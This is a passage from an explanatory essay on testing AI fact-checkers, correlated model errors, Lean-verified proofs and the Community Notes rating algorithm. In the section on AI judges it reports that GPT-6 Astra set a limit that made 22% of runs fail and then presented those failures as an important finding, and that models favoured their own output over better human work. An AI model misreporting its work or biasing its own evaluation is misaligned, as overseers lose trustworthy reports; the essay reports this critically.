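| 1 | True | True | True | True | True |
| 2 | False | False | False | False | False |
| 3 | True | True | True | True | True |
| 4 | Misleading | Misleading | False | Misleading | Misleading |
| 5 | Misleading | True | Misleading | Misleading | True |

The two fact-checkers agree on three claims out of five, or 60%. The first AI is right every time, but it scores only 80% against each fact-checker. The second AI makes the same mistake as fact-checker A on claim 5, so testers who used A's verdicts would score it at 100% and conclude that the worse AI was perfect.

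Disagreement between professional fact-checkers also limits how often an AI can match them. When two fact-checkers disagree, at most one of them is right. If they agree 60% of the time, their average accuracy can't be above 80%, so even an AI that was always right would match them at most 80% of the time on average. Testers therefore need to know how often two professionals match each other, and compare the AI with that figure instead of 100%. An AI could match the professionals as often as they match each other and still be less reliable, for instance if it called some plainly true claims false.

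Fact-checkers agree much more when a claim is clearly true or clearly false. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) looked at posts where users had linked to professional fact-checks more than once, and sorted the verdicts into misleading and not misleading. On average, 97.9% of the verdicts on a post matched the majority verdict. These posts were probably easier to judge than most, since several fact-checks existed, and some of the links may have led to the same article. But the difference from 60% is too large for that alone to explain. Fact-checkers can agree that a politician's statistic is wrong in some way and still disagree about whether it is "mostly false" or "half true". A test is much easier to interpret if it reports separate scores for clear cases and graded ones.

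Written rules also help. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI answers about the news. Experts from journalism, policy and intelligence worked out guidelines and practised applying them. Their agreement on how to classify an answer's sources rose from 0.74 to 0.82, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A more senior expert settled any disagreements.

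However, some of the agreement that rules produce comes from convention. NewsBench's experts label a claim "false" only if there is clear evidence against it, and label every other claim "true", even when the evidence is ambiguous. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but a "true" label doesn't mean that anyone has confirmed the claim.

### Collecting and scoring the AI's verdicts

Testers should use the product the public uses. Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok available to developers matched fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. Testers should also ask each question several times. Grok's replies about the airport video sometimes contradicted each other within a minute, so a single reply could have made it look either reliable or unreliable.

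Testers must also decide what to do when the AI declines to give a verdict. Suppose one AI judges 50 claims out of 100 and gets 48 right, while another judges all 100 and gets 90 right. The first is right 96% of the time when it gives a verdict, but it gives no verdict on half the claims. Testers therefore have to report both how often an AI gives a verdict and how often its verdicts are right.

The scoring rule can change the result even when every verdict stays the same. PolitiFact uses six labels: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and "pants on fire". Researchers often reduce these to two. *DeClarE* (2018) counts "half true" as true, and *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) counts it as false. If 20 out of 100 claims are half true, an AI that calls those 20 true and gets the other 80 right scores 100% under the first rule and 80% under the second.

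Using fewer labels also makes the task easier. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 correctly labeled nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when it had two labels to choose from. With all six, it correctly labeled 10% of the claims in its worst category and 47% in its best. Random guessing would be right half the time with two labels and a sixth of the time with six.

DeVerna and colleagues used all six PolitiFact labels and a score called macro F1. For each label, precision is the share of claims the AI gave that label where PolitiFact agreed, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's claims with that label that the AI found. If an AI calls 50 claims false, and PolitiFact agrees on 40 of them and rated 80 claims false in all, the AI's precision for that label is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. Macro F1 is the average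 of the labels' F1 scores, with each label counting equally. If the six labels were equally common, an AI that always answered "false" would score only about 0.05.

Without web search, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Versions that reasoned at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but it lowered the scores of Google's models, which rarely cited any sources. The largest improvement came from curated evidence, which consisted of summaries of PolitiFact's articles that the researchers selected automatically for each claim. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, this raised the best score from 0.27 to 0.90.

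DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is access to the right information, not how they reason about it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because each summary the models received ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When a model received six summaries, the one for the claim being tested was among them 98% of the time. This shows that models can find a published verdict among several and apply it. That ability is useful because politicians repeat themselves, but the experiment doesn't show that a model given good evidence would reach the right verdict on a claim nobody had checked. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because the study didn't measure how well a second fact-checker using PolitiFact's six labels would have matched its verdicts.

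The 15 models the study tested, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0, are all out of date. Its scores are therefore weak evidence about AI in late 2026, though its lessons about labels and contamination still apply. NewsGuard's January round is more recent, but it tested ChatGPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Full Fact's test is the most recent of the three, but companies have released new models since August.

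### When several AIs agree

A person without reference verdicts might ask three AIs and trust the answer if all three agree. Suppose each is right 90% of the time on claims that are equally likely to be true or false. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or 72.9%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or 0.1%. A unanimous verdict is wrong about 0.14% of the time (0.001 divided by 0.73, the chance that all three agree).

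Now suppose the three AIs have half of their errors in common. Out of 10,000 claims, all three get the same 500 wrong, and each gets another 500 wrong, scattered at random among the rest. Each is still right 90% of the time.

| Out of 10,000 claims | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 7,290 | 8,078 |
| All three wrong | 10 | 501 |
| The AIs disagree | 2,700 | 1,421 |
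| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |

The AIs now agree on 86% of claims instead of 73%, but their unanimous verdicts are wrong about forty times as often. Someone who took frequent agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore wrongly trust them more.

The reliability of a verdict also depends on what share of the claims are false. If only one claim in a hundred were false, a unanimous verdict of "false" would be wrong about 12% of the time even with independent errors, because there would be so many true claims that all three could misjudge.

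Measurements suggest that today's models share a large part of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference verdict was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. With independent errors it would have been right 99.99% of the time. (People also disagreed about many of the pairs, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.)

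Kohli uses the correlation between models' errors to calculate how many independent votes the models are equivalent to. For *k* models with an average correlation of *r*, the number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, come closer to fact-checking, since they had pairs of models judge whether the same claims were true. For some pairs, as many as 37% of the claims that both accepted were false. They express the rate at which two models accept the same false claim as

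*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.3, both accept 8.8% of them, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would bring this down to 7.2%. Halving each model's error rate instead would bring it down to 3.7%.

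The formula helps explain why choosing AIs from different companies protects people less than they might expect. Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from models' internal activity and found that pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers read the verdicts another way. They tested models that anyone can download, some of them small, so the figures may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

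*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tests stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. That is about two and a half times what the correlations between pairs of models would predict, so knowing how often two models fail together isn't enough to work out how often all of them do. The answer key may be wrong for some of the 17, so it is worth rechecking whenever every model disagrees with it.

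Majority voting also helps less when models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so better models may make fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes may be common to every model.

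These studies used sentence pairs, simple facts, mathematics and law. On political posts, Grok and Perplexity contradicted each other often enough that they can't share all their errors. Until someone measures how correlated current models' errors are on political claims, it is safer to treat agreement among several AIs as a second opinion at best. Their disagreement is more informative, because if one AI rates a claim true and another rates it false, at least one is wrong.

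### Why an AI cannot vouch for itself

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right this time. After doing this every day for a month, she concludes that the gauge is very reliable. She has learned nothing about its reliability, since a gauge stuck on "full" would have passed the same test.

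Vogel and Stewart Cohen used cases like this against theories on which a reliable source can give people knowledge even if they have no evidence that it is reliable. On such a theory, if the gauge happens to work, the driver knows each of her premises and seems entitled to the conclusion. William Alston, by contrast, thought a circular argument could justify a person's belief in a source, provided the source really was reliable. But he also saw that such arguments can't help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, because the same kind of argument can be made for both.

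Daniel would be in the same position as the driver if he asked his AI about a hundred claims and then asked it to mark its own answers. A score of 98 would show that the AI mostly agreed with itself. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often models' consistent answers are wrong. The study collected 50 answers to each question from several models. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of difficult science questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model now, but a newer model could also agree with itself and be wrong.

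Failing a consistency check is much more informative than passing one. Gorbett and colleagues use such checks to find errors without reference verdicts. For example, they ask a model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If it answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong. People who trust no fact-checker could still agree on the result. In the models' written answers, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. It can't expose a model that consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, and a developer could train a model to avoid contradictions without making it more accurate.

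Circularity is less obvious when an AI judges other people's work as well as its own. Testers often use AI judges because human graders are slow and expensive. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that models preferred their own output to better human work. If Epoch had relied on those preferences, it would have rated the models too highly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a similar failure in an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

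*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models as judges and found that eight favoured their own output, nine were biased against it and three had almost no bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges ranked medical answers from their own model higher than other judges did. The study had no doctors' ratings, so it can't rule out that some of those answers were better.

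Much of an AI judge's apparent favouritism towards its own answers may come from its limited ability. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for the judges' ability, nearly all the apparent self-preference disappeared on one set of mathematics problems, but it remained on a broader set of multiple-choice questions. A judge that can't solve a problem may prefer its own wrong answer because the same misunderstanding affects both the answer and the judgement. This is still a problem for someone using AI to check AI, since hiding which model wrote an answer wouldn't fix it.

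Testers can check an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones on a sample of claims before using it to score the rest, as Wilde and colleagues did for NewsBench. The judge is then only as reliable as the human verdicts, and people who reject those verdicts have no reason to accept its scores.

### A test that people who distrust each other could accept

Nora and Greg, who came to trust the same AI to very different degrees after five answers about economics, could design a test together. It might work like this:

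1. Each side nominates 200 claims, about half of which it believes are true.
2. For each claim, both sides agree on a record that will decide it. They write down the verdict before anyone asks the AI, and set aside claims on which they can't agree.
3. People from both sides put each claim to the AI several times, in their own words and from ordinary accounts.
4. They publish every claim, record, verdict and answer, along with the claims they set aside.
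5. They repeat the test with new claims whenever the developer changes the model.

If both sides choose the claims together, neither can pick only those that would make the AI look good or bad. Using more claims also gives a more precise estimate of the AI's accuracy. If the AI judges 90% of claims correctly, a test with 400 claims would measure its accuracy to within about 3 percentage points either way, compared with about 19 points for a test with ten.

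Writing down the verdicts first stops people from rejecting a record because they dislike how the AI interpreted it. Nora and Greg may also need other people to settle doubtful cases. Glauser describes a study by Martel and others in which both Democrats and Republicans preferred expert fact-checkers to ordinary people. But participants could consider a jury of ordinary people at least as trustworthy as the experts if it was large enough, its members had consulted one another, and it represented both political sides equally.

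They could judge how far their standards have already split by counting the claims they set aside. If they discard 30 out of 400, they agree on how to settle nearly all the claims they thought worth checking. If they discard 300, even a high score for the AI on the remaining hundred is little evidence of its reliability on the subjects that divide them.

Results for each claim are more useful than a total, because a total can hide a slant. Suppose the AI gets 32 of the 400 claims wrong, and so is right 92% of the time, but 28 of the errors favour Nora's side. If each error had been equally likely to favour either side, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 50,000 tests. Greg would have good reason to distrust the AI on politics, and Nora could check for the slant herself by reading the same list. If the errors were evenly divided, Greg would have to give up his suspicion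 or say which of the verdicts he had agreed to was wrong.

Publishing the claims makes them useless for the next round, since developers can train on them and AIs can find them on the web. NewsBench partly addresses this by replacing about 500 of its roughly 3,000 questions every month. It also has experts with a range of viewpoints, but its organisers recruit them, whereas Nora and Greg would each choose experts from their own side.

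Keeping up with new models may be the hardest part. The leading models in Epoch AI's October 2026 report were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and by November it was testing Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If a test took six months to organise, few people would still be using the model it measured. Nora and Greg could keep a sealed set of claims with agreed verdicts and test each release on a hundred of them. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, but the results would be current.

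They would still have trouble with the question that divided them, whether a rise in the minimum wage had eliminated many jobs, because no single record is enough to settle it. They could include the number of people on restaurant payrolls before and after the rise, but they might disagree about how many there would have been without it. For some claims about the future, they could agree on a rule for deciding the verdict and wait for the outcome, as forecasting contests do.

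## Computer-checked proof as a shared standard

Nora and Greg couldn't settle their dispute about the minimum wage because they had no record that both would accept as final. Mathematicians usually have one, because a proof settles a question for everyone who accepts its starting assumptions, and anyone who doubts it can look for a bad step. But some proofs are now far too long for a person to check, so mathematics has become the clearest case of people accepting reasoning they haven't followed.

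### The four-colour theorem and Simon the Martian

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with about 1,200 hours of computing. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) describes the structure of the proof. If some maps needed five colours, the smallest of them would have to contain at least one of a list of more than a thousand arrangements of regions. But for each arrangement, a computer confirmed that any five-colour map containing it could be shrunk to a smaller map that also needs five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

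Nobody could check all those cases by hand. Appel recalled that the audience at an early talk in Berkeley split by age. People over forty couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under forty couldn't believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko compared the proof to events on an imaginary Mars. Simon, a mathematical genius, begins to announce results by saying that the proof is too long to include but that he has verified it himself. Other Martians sometimes find their own proofs. When they can't, they accept the result because of Simon's prestige, and "Simon says" becomes a recognised way of establishing a theorem.

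Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had much the same form. People's confidence in the machine rests on evidence about how such machines behave, so running the program is a kind of experiment. He concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first theorem mathematicians knew from experience rather than by reasoning alone, and that mathematics was now open to the same kinds of error as experiments.

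Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. If a good mathematician produces a proof that a colleague can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and the same goes for a computer. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that calculation has an empirical side but saw nothing new in this, since people who calculate by hand also rely on having made no mistakes. The theorem's own history supports them. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw only eleven years later. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only from experience, but thought that a computer's report of a proof could be more trustworthy than a person's. But *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) quotes the Fields medalist Pierre Deligne as saying that he didn't believe in proofs done on a computer,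 and believed a proof if he understood it.

A shared standard depends more on whether doubters have something to check than on whether the theorem counts as empirical. Simon's colleagues had only his word and his record. Appel pointed out that worried readers could write their own program and rerun the calculation, but this didn't help people who doubted the 700 pages. In the 2000s the computer scientist Georges Gonthier dealt with both worries by writing out the whole proof, including the reasoning around the calculations, in a form that a program could check.

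### How a proof assistant works

Lean is the proof assistant, or proof-checking program, that mathematicians use most. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013. To prove something in Lean, a person or an AI first needs a formal statement, which expresses the claim in a language with exact rules. Here is a short one, followed by its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
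```

The first line is the statement that, for any two propositions p and q, if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. The letter h is a name for the assumption that p and q are both true.

The second line is the proof, which Lean stores as data. In Lean, a proof of "q and p" is a pair, with a proof of q on the left and a proof of p on the right. The assumption h is a pair in the other order, so the proof puts the right half of h first and the left half second.

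A small program called the kernel then checks that each piece proves what it should. Here it confirms that h.right proves q and h.left proves p. If the author had swapped them, Lean would have rejected the proof. A proof of a famous theorem may have many millions of pieces, but the kernel checks them all the same way. An author can also reuse any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

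Lean's kernel applies the same rules to a proof however the author found it, even if an AI guessed most of it or took a route that makes no sense to anyone. So people who use Lean don't need to know how often the AI is right. With AI fact-checkers, that rate is very hard to measure.

Until recently, few theorems had formal proofs because people had to write them by hand. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that formally proving the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

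### What people still have to trust

The kernel itself can have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-written proofs with proofs built to deceive, and an episode in July 2026 shows why. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. The kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker by Chris Bailey. The false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program (de Moura 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Nanoda had already been fixed, but Kumar's check used a version from the week before. Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after the bug was reported.

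Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence that second checkers are of little use. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared them to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere and that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI from OpenAI had helped find several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught every one.

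A second checker helps, but it helps less if it tends to make the same errors as the first, as is also true of AI fact-checkers. For example, the checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because its author had copied the faulty part of the kernel's design.

Lean now also comes with con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. The official Lean kernel checked that proof. A sceptic who thinks this is circular, because an AI seems to be marking its own answers, can use a different checker. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 checkers for Lean, and people, not Claude, wrote nanoda and lean4lean.

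Every proof also rests on axioms, which are unproved assumptions. Lean has three standard ones, including a version of the axiom of choice, which allows a proof to pick an item from a collection without giving a rule for picking it. A single command lists the axioms behind any theorem and shows whether the author has left a gap, since Lean treats a missing proof as an extra axiom. Some mathematicians reject the axiom of choice and wouldn't accept a theorem that needed it, but they and their colleagues could see exactly which assumption they disagreed about.

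Computers can fail as well. Reservoir, Lean's directory of software packages, lists the operating system and hardware among the things one checking tool depends on. But a fault is very unlikely to explain a result that people have reproduced on many different machines.

The greatest risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means, because no kernel checks for that. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A careless author might write "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers", but Lean's natural numbers include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the careless statement is false. This mistake would come to light, because nobody could prove the statement. The version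 that Anthropic's AI proved does require all three numbers to be above 0, as Asher (2026) notes in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*

A wrong definition can also make a theorem empty, and this is harder to notice because the proof succeeds. A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether any odd number is perfect. Suppose someone writes this definition in Lean but forgets to exclude the number itself. The divisors of any number above 1 then add up to more than the number, so no number above 1 counts as perfect. Lean would correctly accept a short proof that no odd number above 1 is "perfect" in this sense, but the theorem would have nothing to do with actual perfect numbers.

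People can also assume that Lean code supports more than it does. Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had published with Lean code in October 2026. In around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. A theorem can still be correct in such a case, but Lean hasn't checked the argument that people read.

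### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If so, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a more general version for a family of related functions. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude.

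Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean source code instead of publishing a paper, as Maier (2026) describes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than twenty years of full-time work to read the code.

The people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers four requirements:

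| Requirement | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted it for Mathlib |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people, who all obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement and not another | Two independent comparison tools |
| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers |

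Only the first requirement depends on people reading something, and the statement is short: every complex number at which the zeta function is zero, apart from the well-understood exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported this formalization in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit what Claude had found. Nora and Greg took the same precaution in their test by writing down each verdict before asking the AI.

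Mathematicians outside Anthropic also ran the checks. By the evening of the release, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had put the whole proof through three checkers other than the official kernel (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland, 2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished his own check the next day. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems used only the three standard axioms, and Lean's kernel accepted every file. He also ran nanoda on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results depend on, and it found no errors. By comparison, a person who is right about 99% of steps would almost never check even the 400-step argument described earlier without a mistake.

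On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version that proves exactly the same statements in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein's check finished the following day, and two versions of Lean's kernel and four other checkers all accepted it.

An opponent of Anthropic who suspected it of exaggerating could run the same check. She could read the statement in Mathlib, which predates the proof, then download the exported proof from Sutherland's page and run nanoda on it on a computer of her choice. The computer would need about 100 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most home computers have but easy for a university to provide. Sutherland's run of nanoda took 28 minutes on a large machine. If she trusted none of the existing checkers, she could write her own, which Lean's official slides (2026) include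 an open invitation to do. She might object that Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, but they published what someone needs to repeat the work, so she could enter the commands herself.

She wouldn't have to trust Anthropic, Claude or any mathematician who admires them. The Martians had to decide whether Simon was honest and competent, but a valid Lean proof is just as good even if its author is known to lie.

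Most people can't read the statement or run the check, so they have to rely on someone who can, but they have many people to choose from. Someone who distrusts AI companies can listen to an expert who distrusts them too, and the check will give the same result on that expert's computer as on everyone else's.

### Proof without understanding

A computer-checked proof can settle whether a theorem is true before anyone understands why. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, September 2026) contains a declaration by Deligne and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

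The medallists argue that, in the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists worry that AI companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time for this work. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

Someone could sign the declaration and still accept a Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the declaration alone doesn't divide mathematicians over what counts as evidence that a theorem is true. They may still disagree about whether anyone knows a theorem that nobody can explain, and Hila would say that nobody does.

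The proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly supports the medallists' concern. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November it ran to 265 pages. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further hypotheses that it leaves unproved. A mathematician who relied on the guide would know that the Riemann hypothesis was true but would have only part of the explanation.

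People understood some other AI proofs much sooner. In October an AI from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler refutations within days. In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones on certain problems. Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

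Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects more of this. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that a whole community may have to interpret what an AI produces, as with the longest human proofs. The two quick cases give him only limited support, because those proofs may have been easier to read than the 17 million lines. Understanding can also take decades. A quarter of a century after Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, Calude found that every accepted proof of it still needed a computer.

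Formal checking can also correct what experts already accept. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its human proof is about 15,000 pages long. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math reports that its AI agents produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Hardly anyone could have read the whole proof, so mathematicians had trusted one another to check the parts, much like the physicists in Hardwig's example.

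Axiom's version also requires trust, because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked how the code defines the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If a mistyped definition had left a real group off the list, that group would have been a counterexample, and no valid proof could exist. But this reasoning wouldn't catch every mistake, as the empty theorem about perfect numbers shows.

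More theorems will be in this position if AI writes definitions faster than people can read them. Buzzard and six other specialists are optimistic about AI's role in mathematics, but they oppose calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard et al., 2026) warns that formalising mathematics badly will probably cause lasting damage.

### Claims that Lean cannot check

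Lean can check claims about anything people can define exactly, including computer programs. Slides from Lean describe how an AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. But a formal proof only establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. When the assumptions concern the world outside the computer, people have to check them some other way.

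Ruth could write a formal proof of how rarely chance alone would produce a gap in deaths as large as the one in the heart drug trial. Anyone who doubted her arithmetic could check it in Lean, whatever they thought of Ruth or of AI. No proof could establish that the researchers counted the deaths correctly, that they assigned patients at random, or that the drug would work as well for other patients, so Daniel's neighbour could doubt all three while accepting every theorem in Mathlib.

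## Shared standards for claims that cannot be proved

Most disputes that divide people are about what someone saw, counted or caused, and formal proof cannot settle them. People who distrust each other need something else that both would accept, such as a correction that people on both sides approve, a source that either side can trace, the outcome of a debate between two AIs, or a record of predictions.

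### Approval by opponents

Community Notes requires a note to be approved by raters who usually disagree with each other. To trust a note, a reader only has to believe that people who see things as she does were among those who approved it, even if she doesn't follow its reasoning.

At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so a large enough group from one side could get a note displayed on its own. The company, then called Twitter, changed the rule in March 2022, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, describe the algorithm that they and others at Twitter designed to replace it. It treats each rating as a number, 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful, and predicts it like this:

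predicted rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The positions are points on a single axis of disagreement. No one labels the raters as left or right. The program calculates the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, so raters who like the same notes end up close together. The predicted rating goes up when a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, because the product of their positions is positive, and goes down when they are on opposite sides. Under the 2022 rules, Twitter displayed a note only if its helpfulness term was at least 0.40.

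Suppose the general average is 0.3, every rater's leniency is zero, and 100 people rate two notes. Of the raters, 88 are at −1 on the axis and 12 are at +1.

| | Partisan note | Other note |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the 88 | 88 | 66 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the 12 | 0 | 9 |
| "Helpful" ratings overall | 88% | 75% |
| Note's position | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.20 | 0.45 |

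For the partisan note, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one, which is exactly how they voted. Its position accounts for most of its popularity, and its helpfulness falls well short of 0.40. The other note is less popular but equally popular with both groups, so it passes. The old 84% rule would have displayed the partisan note and rejected the other. (The real system also pulls every note's helpfulness towards zero, which matters most for notes with few ratings.)

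Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm on Twitter users who weren't part of the programme. In a survey of 7,387 people, those who saw notes chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than those who saw no note. Notes chosen by the 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%. A later survey of 15,935 people included notes that scored somewhat below the threshold for public display. The notes in this survey still reduced agreement by 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. However, nearly 80% of Democrats called the notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

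People who distrust X can check much of this themselves, because X publishes the code and the ratings. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) re-estimated the helpfulness scores from the public data. Given one note that X had displayed and one it had rejected as unhelpful, their scores ranked the displayed one higher 99.3% of the time.

### Where opponents do not agree

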